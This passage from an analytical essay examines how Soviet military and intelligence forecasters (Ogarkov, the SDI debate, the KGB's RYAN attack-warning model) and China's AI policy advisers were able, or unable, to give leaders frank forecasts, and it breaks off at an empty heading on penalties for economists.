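### How he could publish it

Ogarkov made his case in the official press, with articles in *Red Star*, the government newspaper *Izvestiya* and the party's main journal, *Kommunist*, and books from the military publishing house. He used the approved language of Marxist philosophy to argue that a growing quantity of weapons eventually changes the nature of war. He also presented many of the new weapons as American projects. FitzGerald notes that Soviet military writers often discussed "US doctrine" to discuss their own, much as civilian forecasters included predictions in their attacks on "bourgeois futurology".

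The articles drew on a large amount of secret staff work. A colleague told the interviewers that Danilevich had written much of what appeared under Ogarkov's name. Danilevich directed the team that wrote a top-secret, three-volume guide to strategy between 1977 and 1986. He recalled how the General Staff's expectations for a war in Europe changed.

| Period | How long the General Staff expected a war to stay non-nuclear |
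|---|---|
| Early 1970s | Hours or days |
| 1977 | Five or six days |
| 1979 | The whole first operation, as far as France |
| 1980–81 | Possibly the entire war |

Danilevich gave these dates from memory in 1990, but Ogarkov's published work is consistent with them. In 1979 Ogarkov wrote in a military encyclopedia that a world war might begin, and continue for some time, with only conventional weapons.

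Military writers could also disagree in print about technology. In the 1960s, one group argued that nobody could build a defence against nuclear weapons and that nuclear war was therefore pointless. Opponents replied that this group had misread future technical trends and that a reliable defence was possible. The opponents' view was dominant from late 1965, but Nikol'skiy, a leading member of the first group, was still able to publish a book restating his case in 1970. His view returned to favour after Leonid Brezhnev declared in 1977 that the Soviet Union was not seeking the superiority needed for a first strike. The debate was a narrow form of pluralistic forecasting, though political leaders strongly influenced which side prevailed.

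The General Staff forecast enemy weapons well but was less frank about the effects of nuclear war. In 1972 it showed Brezhnev and Kosygin computer models predicting that an American first strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens, destroy 85% of industry and reduce the armed forces to a thousandth of their strength. According to Danilevich, both men were visibly terrified. His superiors "buried" the results and did not publish his summary of the study because they thought it would damage morale. The staff adjusted later models to make the damage look smaller, for example by assuming that more warheads would miss or fail to explode. Danilevich believed that this made leaders somewhat more willing to fight a nuclear war until the early or mid-1980s.

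### Why Ogarkov lost his post

Ogarkov suddenly lost his post in September 1984, and the reason remains uncertain. An obituary in The Independent linked his removal to the leaders' growing feeling that the defence budget had become a burden on society. In 1985, Time's *Soviet Union* reported that his call for more non-nuclear weapons and his public attacks on the United States had apparently put him at odds with the ageing Politburo.

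FitzGerald found no evidence of a dispute within the armed forces over new technology. Dmitri Ustinov, the defence minister, and Sergei Akhromeyev, who succeeded Ogarkov, had published similar views. But she relied on published writings, and a quarrel over money could easily have stayed secret. Ustinov and Ogarkov did at least differ in tone at a conference in June 1983, when Ustinov warned against rushing untested ideas into practice and Ogarkov attacked bureaucratic habits.

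Whatever the reason for Ogarkov's removal, the authorities did not silence him. The Economist's *Light on Soviet Armed Forces* reported in November 1984 that he had appeared in East Berlin as head of a new western command and was "evidently not in full disgrace". He published another article that autumn and a book the following April, both repeating his main arguments. His removal is therefore poor evidence that the regime punished accurate forecasts.

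### How the Pentagon took up the idea

Some Western analysts still described Ogarkov as a believer in fighting and winning nuclear wars, although his writings were on sale in Moscow. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a small group that compared the long-term strength of rival powers, read the Soviet literature more carefully. Its director, Andrew Marshall, recalled in a foreword to the 2002 edition of Krepinevich's study that his staff first noticed the Soviet interest in a new kind of warfare in the mid- to late 1970s. American engineers were developing the underlying technology, but Soviet theorists were thinking more about its consequences. Because Soviet officers seemed so worried, Marshall's office concluded that the United States should invest more in these systems to worry them further.

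In 1991 Marshall began a formal study of whether the Soviet theorists were right, and assigned it to Andrew Krepinevich, an army officer on his staff. According to *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, a later study by the think tank CSBA, Krepinevich was to test the idea that precision munitions, wide-area sensors and computerised command would fundamentally change war. He kept the Soviet term "military-technical revolution" but stressed that new technology would cause one only if armed forces also built it into weapons, found new ways to fight with them, and reorganised. Germany, for example, had worked out by 1940 how to use tanks and aircraft, which France also had.

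When Krepinevich circulated his assessment in July 1992, he could compare the Soviet forecast with a recent war. In early 1991, an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait with the help of satellites, precision weapons and computerised planning. He wrote that American forces might have been the first to use the reconnaissance-strike complex described in Soviet theory.

He was cautious in his claims, comparing the war to Cambrai, the 1917 battle that gave an early glimpse of what tanks could do. American forces had taken nearly six months to connect their systems, and had then realised only a fraction of the systems' potential. They had trouble finding mobile missile launchers and assessing bomb damage, and the Iraqis had neglected some simple countermeasures. A one-sided war against a weaker opponent was an easy test, and the people assessing the results worked in an office that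 had taken the idea seriously for more than a decade.

Soviet officers also saw the Gulf War as an uncomfortable confirmation. Marshal Viktor Kulikov, who had commanded the Warsaw Pact's forces, said that the Soviet military would have to reassess the quality of its weapons. According to a US Department of Defense report, Russian theorists dated the new revolution from the war. They wrongly predicted that precision weapons and weapons based on new physical principles would replace nuclear weapons within eight to ten years.

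### The Soviet debate over Star Wars

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a programme to develop defences that could destroy nuclear missiles in flight. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". According to *The Strategic Offense Initiative* in Physics Today, recent experiments with beam weapons had encouraged him. Soviet leaders immediately accused him of trying to make a first strike safe for the United States. The KGB was already running RYAN, its watch for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997) concludes that the war scare of those years affected the Soviet response to SDI.

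Soviet engineers had already tried to develop lasers for missile defence in the 1970s, in a large programme called Terra-3. The government cancelled it in 1978 because the lasers weren't good enough to stop warheads. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs what happened next, largely from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the party's Central Committee. Most of these papers were written at the time, which makes them stronger evidence than the participants' contradictory memoirs.

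Soon after Reagan's speech, the government's Military Industrial Commission asked a group of scientists, officers and industry representatives, chaired by the physicist Evgenii Velikhov, to assess beam weapons. The group concluded that even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000.

Velikhov also edited a public, book-length study of space weapons for the Committee of Soviet Scientists, with the space scientist Roald Sagdeev and the security analyst Andrei Kokoshin. Drafts were circulating in Moscow in 1983, and the authors worked closely with American scientists. Podvig thinks it almost certain that the secret report and the public ones reached very similar conclusions.

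The arms industry saw SDI as a good argument for more money, since its design bureaus had been working on similar space weapons since the 1970s with little success. The sceptical reports may even have helped the industry by recommending further research. On 15 July 1985 the leadership approved two enormous packages of projects. One covered ground-based defences. The other included space lasers and anti-satellite weapons, along with nearly every Soviet rocket and satellite programme then under way. The leadership wanted the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed a full missile defence, but did not commit to deploying one.

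The industry won in 1985, even though the leadership's own experts had given it a sound forecast. Political and military leaders who worried that missile defences would make war more likely had no practical alternative, and the industry normally ignored such concerns in its planning.

### Why the sceptics prevailed in 1987

The alternative to copying an American shield was to defeat it cheaply. A laser in space has to hold its beam on a missile while the engines are burning. If the missile spins, the beam's heat spreads around its body, and the hottest point receives about a third as much on average. If new engines also cut the burn from three minutes to one, each laser has a third of the time. In this simplified example, the Americans would need about nine times as many lasers to stop the same number of missiles.

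Soviet engineers studied both measures, as well as decoys and manoeuvring warheads. They also considered giving the heavy SS-18 missile eight separate second stages, so that one target would soon become eight. Other teams worked on ground-launched weapons to destroy the American satellites. Most of these projects used proven technology and were relatively inexpensive.

On 14 October 1986, two days after the Reykjavik summit broke up over SDI, the Politburo asked the military and industry to speed up work on countermeasures. The leadership approved two programmes in the summer of 1987. By the Washington summit that December, Soviet negotiators had effectively dropped their objections to SDI, and the two sides signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles.

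The Skif space laser shows how far priorities had changed. In 1985 the leaders ordered the industry to launch a mock-up quickly. By early 1987 they were worried that testing a weapon in orbit would hurt the arms talks, so officials cancelled the experiments that looked like weapons tests. The Politburo approved the launch at the last moment, on 15 May, and a software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit. Work on the next spacecraft had stopped by September.

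Podvig argues that the technical assessments and the arms talks both mattered. The countermeasures gave leaders the confidence to reduce their missile forces, and the talks gave them a reason to resist their own industry. Velikhov's group had given the government its estimate years earlier, so new information about beam weapons can't explain the whole change, and the leaders also needed a policy that made the forecast useful to them.

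The United States was an open society, but its official forecast was no better than the Soviet one in this case. American scientists had argued publicly about the US plans from the beginning, yet technical difficulties and costs still forced the government to scale them back. The Soviet leadership also supported an ambitious programme for two years, even though its own experts had given it reason to doubt the programme. Podvig rejects the popular theory that the race to match SDI ruined the Soviet economy, because most of the Soviet programme already existed or never got beyond paper research.

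### Why these forecasters could be frank

Secrecy gave Velikhov's commission some protection, since its members could doubt an expensive line of research without embarrassing anyone in public. It can't explain why Ogarkov could speak freely, because he wrote for newspapers. Ogarkov's rank helped him, as did Velikhov's scientific reputation in his own case. But Kirillin and Schürer also held high office, and their warnings about the economy led to little action.

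The subject of each forecast was probably more important. Ogarkov was describing what a foreign enemy might do, and a general who warns of new enemy weapons also makes a case for better weapons of his own. Velikhov told the leaders that an American threat was less urgent than it looked, which agreed with the official position since 1977 that no defence could reliably stop a nuclear attack. Neither man had to say that a leader's favourite policy had failed. The General Staff suppressed the 1972 study, which came closer to such a criticism.

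Soviet experts could also check their forecasts against information from the United States. American companies and government agencies published a great deal about their weapons, and American scientists discussed SDI with Velikhov's group. Martinez's finding about trade figures is similar, because those figures can be checked against a partner country's records.

Comparison with the United States was risky because a rival can mislead on purpose. Danilevich complained that American ideas about missile bases had "confused us terribly" and that the General Staff had to investigate all of them. Relying on a rival's projects also makes the Soviet forecast of precision weapons less impressive. Krepinevich traces Soviet interest in these weapons partly to anxiety about American projects such as Assault Breaker, a 1970s plan for striking armoured forces deep behind the front. Ogarkov and his staff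 understood the significance of these projects earlier than most, but they didn't have to predict that someone would try to build such weapons.

### Seeing a technology and being able to build it

The General Staff could write new doctrine by itself. From 1981 Ogarkov argued that armies should plan for operations across a whole theatre of war instead of one sector of the front, and he could pursue that change with maps, exercises and new commands. But a reconnaissance-strike complex also needed reliable software and large numbers of reliable chips and sensors, all from an industry whose computers were several years behind IBM's and often arrived late.

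The military was also in a weak position as the arms industry's customer. Ustinov had spent about thirty years in that industry before he became defence minister in 1976. Danilevich thought Ustinov understood technology better than any other leader and ordered much useful research. But when weapons weren't ready, Ustinov scolded the manufacturers and then usually accepted the weapons anyway, whereas his predecessor, Andrei Grechko, had refused them. As a result, Danilevich said, the military built its strategy around the weapons that industry supplied instead of asking for the weapons its strategy required.

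Personal connections influenced the choice of designs as well. Danilevich arrived at the General Staff believing that every decision rested on careful research, but he found that a leader would often call a proposal nonsense and order something else. Soviet engineers began work on cruise missiles in the 1950s, when the designer Vladimir Chelomei had Nikita Khrushchev's support, and at first kept pace with the Americans. Work stopped in the 1960s and early 1970s as the emphasis moved to ballistic missiles. When it resumed in the late 1970s, the Americans had a new generation of cruise missiles and the Soviet Union had to catch up again.

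In September 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, Danilevich said that American cruise missiles with conventional warheads had been highly effective in the Gulf War when combined with good targeting. He believed that his country could no longer afford to develop such missiles.

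## The KGB's computer-aided watch for a nuclear attack

The Soviet leaders who received sound advice about American missile defences also spent ten years watching for an American surprise attack that never came. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, called this watch RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", though some officers added a V for "surprise" and called it VRYAN. A computer model in Moscow estimated how far the Soviet Union was falling behind the United States, while intelligence officers abroad checked long lists of possible warning signs. The model's estimates were broadly right, but the KGB drew the wrong conclusion from them.

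### What the computer calculated

The fullest description of the model is in the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret report by a panel that advised the American president. The US government released it in 2015 with many of the sources blacked out. The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and told the Politburo that it could no longer judge the balance between the two countries without one. The model went into use in 1979 and worked roughly like this:

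1. Military and economic specialists built a database of 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the factors they thought had decided the Second World War.
2. A KGB unit of about 200 people kept the data up to date. Gosplan supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.
3. The program combined everything into one score for Soviet economic, military and political power, with American power fixed at 100.
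4. The Politburo reportedly received the results once a month.

The model calculated a number for what Soviet officials called the "correlation of forces", the overall political, economic and military balance between the two blocs.

| Soviet score (United States = 100) | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable safety margin |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The reading for 1984 |
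| 40 | The critical threshold |

The board gives no other score. Some KGB officers at first hoped that technical progress would raise the Soviet score. But according to the CIA historian Fischer, the KGB used the program in early 1981 for an estimate that concluded the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War.

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The report also contains a claim, from a redacted source, that the Soviet Union would then attack first within a few weeks. The board found no evidence that the Politburo had made such a plan, or that anyone had connected the model to military operations. It also couldn't determine how much the scores influenced the Politburo, though it suspected that the leaders would trust a numerical score because nearly all of them had trained as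 engineers.

The number depended heavily on the weights. Suppose Soviet military power was 90% of the American level, political power 50% and economic power 40%. If the economy counts for 60% and the other two for 20% each, the score is 52, which is below the safe level. If the economy and the military count for 40% each and politics for 20%, the score is 62, which is safe. The board never saw the individual elements, so nobody outside can check whether 45 was a fair estimate. The Second World War was also an odd basis for the weights, because it was a long contest of industry and manpower, while a nuclear war might be over in hours.

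The general message was right, though. In March 1983 Marshal Ogarkov privately told an American journalist that the Soviet Union couldn't equal the quality of American weapons "for a generation or two". He explained that modern weapons depended on computers, and that even the Defence Ministry didn't have one in every office. The KGB was reporting much the same decline to the Politburo, so this part of RYAN counts against the idea that closed systems always hide bad news. It probably helped that the KGB could report a low score without accusing any particular minister of failure, and could use it as a reason to ask for more staff.

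### Why no reading could correct the premise

The KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever became clearly superior to the Soviet Union. Their computer model compared the strength of the two countries but did not test whether superiority would lead the United States to attack.

If the score starts at 45 and Soviet strength grows by 2% a year while American strength grows by 4%, the score falls to about 40, the critical threshold, after six years. The KGB would then be close to telling the Politburo that the country was no longer safe, even though the Soviet Union had grown stronger and the American growth may have come largely from selling home computers.

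Later events couldn't easily refute the premise either. If no attack came, analysts could conclude that Soviet strength had prevented one when the score was above 40, or that the attack was still on its way when it was below 40. The years 1945 to 1949 provided a better test, because the United States was then the only country with nuclear weapons and did not use them against the Soviet Union. But more data on the current balance, or a faster computer, would not have added that evidence to the calculation.

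A second team of KGB analysts might not have helped much. Many of the KGB's senior specialists on the United States had serious reservations about the views of Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and later party leader. But according to the board, they agreed with him that a much stronger United States might strike first.

Other senior officials saw the United States differently. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving ambassador in Washington, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders after Stalin had considered the American political system the best guarantee against an unprovoked attack. In May 1983 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Politburo that he didn't think the Americans would dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason. He added that Canada, Britain, France and West Germany were also against a first strike. His remarks appear in Schaefer, Jones and Fischer's commentary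 in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of translated files from the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. The Politburo therefore heard an argument against the premise, but the KGB kept collecting evidence as if it were settled.

### What officers had to look for

Andropov announced the watch at a conference of KGB officers in May 1981, where he said the United States was preparing for a surprise nuclear attack. He gave a special institute until November to write instructions for the KGB's stations abroad. Its staff asked for more time but did not get it, and some officers later blamed the deadline for badly designed requirements.

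The KGB sent the first instructions that November to its stations in the United States, Western Europe, Japan and parts of the Third World. In February 1983 it made the task a permanent assignment, because the United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Headquarters estimated that NATO would need seven to ten days between a preliminary decision to attack and the attack itself. Stations had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new to say.

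The KGB's catalogue of November 1984 lists 292 indicators under five headings: politics, the military, the intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. Officers were to watch the White House parking lot and check how the US National Archives treated its most important documents. They also kept track of two presidential aircraft equipped to operate during a nuclear war, which really were part of American plans to keep the government running. Nate Jones, one of the collection's commentators, thinks the full list makes RYAN look more rational than earlier accounts did.

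Some of the requests were much less sensible. The KGB told officers to monitor the movement of gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings. It asked the London station to watch for mass slaughter of cattle and a rise in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are unpaid.

Fischer traces this approach to the German invasion of 1941. Stalin had received many detailed warnings but rejected them, partly because he thought an enemy could plant false information on his spies. He preferred indirect signs that would be hard to fake. His head of military intelligence watched the price of mutton in occupied Europe, expecting the Germans to slaughter sheep for winter coats before they attacked. Hitler planned to win by autumn, so he made no such preparations. The KGB was determined not to miss another surprise attack. If Fischer is right, Stalin's refusal to believe accurate warnings in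 1941 helped produce a system forty years later in which the KGB demanded warnings of any quality.

The KGB also relied on visible signs because it lacked well-placed spies. It mainly wanted documents showing a decision to go to war, but an East German report of 1986 admitted that nobody had yet obtained any. The KGB and its East German partners had good agents only at NATO headquarters. These agents supplied detailed information on NATO's crisis-management system, which was designed to warn of an attack by the Soviet bloc. The KGB decided that NATO could use the same system to prepare its own attack, so even reassuring evidence fitted the KGB's premise that NATO might be planning one.

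Long lists of indicators produce false alarms. The East Germans reported in 1986 that they could cover 226 of the 292 indicators to some degree. If each of those had a 5% chance of looking unusual in an ordinary fortnight, watchers would find about 11 warning signs every time they reported, and would need to know that this was normal. In his essay for Schaefer and colleagues, Fischer says the two services don't seem to have ranked or weighted the indicators. The files also contain no threshold for how many unusual signs would have counted as a prediction of war.

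### Reports that their authors didn't believe

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, provided most of the evidence on how stations responded. He described a vicious circle in which headquarters demanded alarming information, officers supplied it against their own judgement, and headquarters became alarmed and demanded more.

According to the board, none of the political officers working on RYAN in London believed that an attack was close. Two of them complained to the head of the station that Moscow was mistaken, and thought the station's own alarmist reports might be partly to blame. In March 1984 the station's officers read about a cruise missile exercise in a British newspaper and sent Moscow a top-priority cable about it, marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after hearing a BBC report. When the station reported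 a local campaign for blood donors, headquarters praised the report as especially interesting.

KGB field reports customarily left out their specific sources, so an analyst in Moscow couldn't tell that a cable had begun as a newspaper story. Several stations reading the same Western press could also appear to confirm one another. KGB officers in London inflated harmless news to satisfy an anxious boss. Moscow required a report and praised the alarming ones, which was enough incentive even without fear of prison.

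They weren't entirely obedient, however. The London station often missed its fortnightly deadline, and Moscow had to send reminders.

Gordievsky had reason to make his story dramatic, because a greater danger made him seem more important. Fischer found that some of Gordievsky's accusations against supposed Soviet agents were wrong, but judged his account of RYAN reliable. Two other former KGB officers, Oleg Kalugin and Yuri Shvets, confirmed that the programme existed, and Shvets wrote that its reports went into the Politburo's daily briefing books. Gordievsky published only the first page of the main 1983 cable as a facsimile and the rest in English translation, but KGB annual reports and the Stasi files support Gordievsky's general account.

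### Doubts among the allies

In his memoirs, Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, called RYAN a burdensome waste of time. By then he had good reason to distance himself from the programme, but Stasi notes show that he had doubts while it was running.

In August 1984 Wolf met Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence. Shapkin said the indicators needed to be revised and made more precise, and warned of the danger of being deceived by them. Wolf added a note that the two services must constantly assess whether events really amounted to a crisis. He also remarked that Soviet plans for using computers tended not to be carried out. Officials at this level could therefore discuss false alarms quite openly, as long as they were trying to improve RYAN and not questioning its purpose.

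Wolf's minister, Erich Mielke, had a different objection. He repeatedly asked the KGB to consider other ways a war might start, especially a crisis in Central Europe that got out of control, but according to Fischer's essay, the Soviets ignored him. Such a crisis was arguably a more realistic danger than a surprise attack, and it mattered a great deal to East Germany, where much of the fighting would have taken place.

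The East Germans obeyed anyway, but slowly. Mielke didn't order systematic collection until February 1985, and it took more than another year to set up a centre to monitor the indicators. In July 1984 the KGB created a new division for RYAN with about 50 officers. It planned 300 posts in all but struggled to find qualified people.

These dates support historians who think that RYAN was less developed than Gordievsky suggested. On 7 November 1983, supposedly near the height of the crisis, an East German official summarised recent talks with Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence. According to the abstract in the University of Maryland's *Project RYaN* archive, Kryuchkov said that the KGB was still working on the problem of a surprise attack and that nobody had yet made any central decisions. The KGB had by then been sending its stations instructions for two years, so it seems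 to have asked for warnings well before it had a proper system for judging them.

### How afraid were the leaders?

The board concluded that important Soviet leaders genuinely feared an American first strike. It held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials and read hundreds of documents, including secret Soviet instructions that resembled the public warnings about war. It criticised American analysts for dismissing those warnings as propaganda.

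Its best evidence is that the Soviet Union took burdensome precautions. From May 1981 the navy required missile submarines under repair to be ready to launch within 48 hours instead of eight days. In March 1984 the Politburo decided not to lend army trucks and soldiers for the harvest, for the first time since the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Governments seldom accept such burdens just to impress foreigners. But a government might also accept them because relations were getting worse and its forces were vulnerable, without expecting an attack that year.

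In his 1997 monograph, Fischer also treated the fear as real and found some reasons for it. In 1981 a fleet of 83 ships from the United States and its allies slipped past Soviet surveillance into northern waters. In April 1983 American naval aircraft practised a bombing run over a Soviet-held island north of Japan. The KGB calculated that the Pershing II could reach distant Soviet targets in four to six minutes. It seems to have overestimated this threat, since the missile's range was about 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany. Soviet-bloc sources put the range at 2,500 kilometres.

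Sergei Tarasenko, a former Soviet diplomat, also supported this view at a conference in 1993. He recalled that in late 1983 his superior showed him a secret KGB paper reporting that the United States had prepared everything for a first strike. His office then had to suggest to the Politburo how to respond politically. Tarasenko was recalling events from ten years earlier, but his account suggests that the KGB's conclusions reached policymakers.

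Andropov was less certain in private than his orders implied. In 1981 he told Mielke that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He thought the Americans wanted enough military superiority to force the Soviet Union to give way, but added that he might be wrong. After reading this and the other Stasi files, Fischer moderated his earlier view and described the Soviets as nervous, "but not to the point of shaking in their boots".

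Much of the argument concerns Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise from 7 to 11 November 1983 to practise the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Gordievsky claimed that the world came closer to nuclear war during the exercise than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The board reported that Soviet forces moved nuclear weapons by helicopter to the units that would use them, flew more than 36 intelligence missions, and suspended other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.

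The historian Simon Miles disputes this account in *The War Scare that Wasn't*. According to the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?*, he argues that the alert in East Germany and Poland began and ended before the exercise started. If he is right, the exercise can't have kept Soviet forces on alert, though they might have been preparing for it. The board's dates contradict his, but officials blacked out much of the board's evidence for them.

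Gordievsky also described an urgent telegram, sent on 8 or 9 November, which wrongly told KGB stations that American bases had gone on alert. Fischer pointed out that the telegram is missing from the cables Gordievsky published. Another American researcher asked several senior Soviet political and military officials about Able Archer, and none of them had heard of it. This makes it unlikely that the Politburo was close to ordering a nuclear strike that week. It doesn't rule out a dangerous mistake by air force commanders who had armed aircraft and little information.

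The available documents establish that RYAN existed, that it assumed the United States had hostile intentions, and that Moscow rewarded alarming reports. They don't include the KGB's RYAN report for November 1983 or any record of how the Politburo discussed the monthly scores. If those papers survive, they are in Russian archives that are still closed.

Historians also disagree about when the fear faded. The board, relying partly on Gordievsky, dated the change to the middle of 1984, when KGB officers began to treat RYAN as a ritual. But the Stasi files show that the KGB was adding staff to RYAN at that time. Both could be true, since the leadership could have become calmer while the bureaucracy it had set up kept growing.

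RYAN continued long after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and relations with the United States improved. In a September 1987 document about signs of "a sudden nuclear missile attack", the KGB reported on NATO's plans to eliminate intermediate-range missiles. Stations were still sending reports every two weeks when the head of foreign intelligence cancelled the programme in November 1991, a month before the Soviet Union dissolved.

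## China's AI strategy and the limits of its internal debate

Chinese leaders get advice on AI from a much wider range of people than Soviet leaders did on computers. Many of their experts trained in American laboratories, most read foreign research as soon as it appears, and private companies learn from customers whether their decisions were right. But the Communist Party still punishes some people for unwelcome statements about the economy. China is a fairer test of the effects of political limits than the Soviet Union was, because its experts aren't also cut off from the rest of the world.

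### How advice reaches the leaders

Much of the formal advice comes from academicians, the senior members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Their reports go to the State Council, China's cabinet. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) advises on the economy and society, and most ministries have their own research institutes. Researchers put sensitive findings in "internal reference" reports, which circulate only among officials. A leader who finds a report useful may write an instruction on it, and some institutes reward the researcher when that happens. This encourages researchers to send findings to leaders, but also to select findings that leaders will like.

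The Politburo also holds regular study sessions with outside lecturers. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, lectured on AI in October 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University did so in April 2025. After both sessions, state media reported party leader Xi Jinping's remarks at length but disclosed almost nothing about the lectures, so outsiders can't tell whether Xi heard anything he disliked.

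Chinese lawmakers have heard bad news about the country's position in AI. In April 2024 the academician Sun Ninghui told the standing committee of the national legislature that the United States had long led in core AI capabilities while China followed. He expected China's shortfall in talent, algorithms, data and computing power to last a long time. The legislature published the lecture on its website.

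Company founders are a newer source of advice. In January 2025 Premier Li Qiang invited Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, to a meeting about the government's annual work report. Liang attended Xi's symposium for private business a month later. Outsiders can test a founder's products, which makes it harder for him to mislead a minister about what his models can do, but he also needs the government's goodwill.

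These channels are not fully independent, because the same senior scientists appear in several of them. Zheng specialises in combining human and machine intelligence, which was already one of the main directions in the 2017 national AI plan. If the same academicians write the plan, sit on its committees and then lecture the Politburo, the leaders may hear the same forecast several times.

### The 2017 plan and AI Plus

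The 2017 plan grew largely out of a study at the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and former vice-president of the academy, argued that AI was entering a new stage he called "AI 2.0". He expected progress in five areas: learning from big data, combining text with images and sound, coordinating crowds over the internet, joining human and machine intelligence, and building machines that act on their own. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, which gave his argument a much larger audience in China.

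The State Council adopted all five areas in its New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017, and Pan later chaired the plan's advisory committee. The government wanted the core AI industry to be worth 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and a trillion in 2030, and it wanted China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. One widely quoted Chinese count put the core industry at 578 billion yuan in 2023, already above the 2025 target. The planners had aimed too low, which is unusual for a long-range official forecast. But this is weak evidence of foresight, because Chinese institutions decide which companies belong to the "core" industry and no trading partner keeps a matching figure to check the count against.

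The second big policy was the "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025, which is meant to spread AI through the whole economy. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, lists its six areas as science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. According to Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, the government wants adoption of new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. (An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by itself instead of only answering questions.)

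Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, thinks this reflects a real difference in outlook. He told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Xi sees AI as a technology that enables a huge number of industries. Americans ask whether each new result brings artificial general intelligence (AGI) closer, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

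AI Plus is a sensible bet if AI turns out to resemble electricity, because the gains would go to countries that use it well. It is a much worse bet if the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could then dominate the others. In that case a country would do better to use its scarce chips to train the most capable model it could. Sheehan doubts that superintelligence would give anyone such a decisive advantage, and says that nuclear security specialists also find the idea hard to accept. China's leaders may therefore have made a reasonable judgement on an unsettled question, and their choice of AI Plus isn't enough to show that nobody dared to tell them about AGI.

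The adoption targets could still make adoption figures misleading. A local official who must reach 90% can count a hospital as an AI user whether or not its doctors find the software helpful. The ministry's forecast would then come true on paper. Gendin hinted at the same problem with Soviet plans in 1970.

### What experts can argue about

Chinese scientists disagree openly about how to reach AGI. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), Hannas, Chang and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected prominent Chinese researchers' doubts that such models would be enough to reach AGI. The study also described state support for other approaches, including AI modelled on the brain and "embodied" AI that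 learns by acting in the physical world.

Zhu Songchun, who left the University of California in 2020 to run a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, is one of the best-known critics. He compares today's models to parrots, which need much repetition, and wants machines more like crows, which solve new problems from a few examples. In 2023 he proposed that China treat AGI as it had once treated its nuclear weapons and satellite programme. He could therefore publicly doubt the most popular method while asking the government to spend more on AGI.

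The CSET study collects critiques, so it shows that disagreement exists but not how common it is. Several of the critics also run laboratories that work on alternatives to language models, so their doubts help them raise money. Prominent Western scientists have criticized language models in very similar ways, which suggests that the Chinese researchers were taking part in an international debate rather than repeating an official line.

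Company leaders hold other views. Thompson reports that a leaked transcript of an investors' meeting in May 2026 showed that Liang was committed to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another American think tank, told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than most people believe. He added that the companies see themselves as fast followers who can use American work on safety.

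People can also question whether AI is worth the investment. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes an article by the scholar Jiang Yuhao in a Chinese policy journal. Jiang argued that huge investment in AI had brought little improvement in productivity outside the technology industry, and that current models were mostly limited to repetitive work that people can write down as rules. His criticism was safer to make because he aimed it chiefly at the United States.

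Criticism of Chinese investment is also possible when it comes from the top. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province had to build up AI, computing power and electric vehicles. After a remark like that, an economist can warn about wasteful data centres without sounding disloyal.

The party's theoretical press has also admitted serious weaknesses. In June 2026, Yang Jianlei acknowledged in the party journal *Red Flag Manuscript* that foreigners still controlled the supply of the best training chips and that the West had led most of the central breakthroughs from deep learning to large models. Yang blamed this partly on a Chinese habit of improving other people's inventions.

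But Yang was much firmer about what AI is. He used Marxist theory to classify it as a new tool of production with no independent mind, and warned that both panic about machines replacing people and blind faith in algorithms could lead to "strategic misjudgment". Writers who must start from the premise that AI is a tool will find it hard to ask what happens when it stops behaving like one. Yang's argument is the clearest sign of official doctrine shaping Chinese forecasts of AI, though other authors in the official press took up that question a few months later.

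Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls the Chinese approach "managed pluralism". The phrase fits these examples well. The writers disagreed about methods, costs and the size of China's lag, but none argued that Xi had chosen the wrong strategy or that the party should have less control over the technology.

### Penalties for economists

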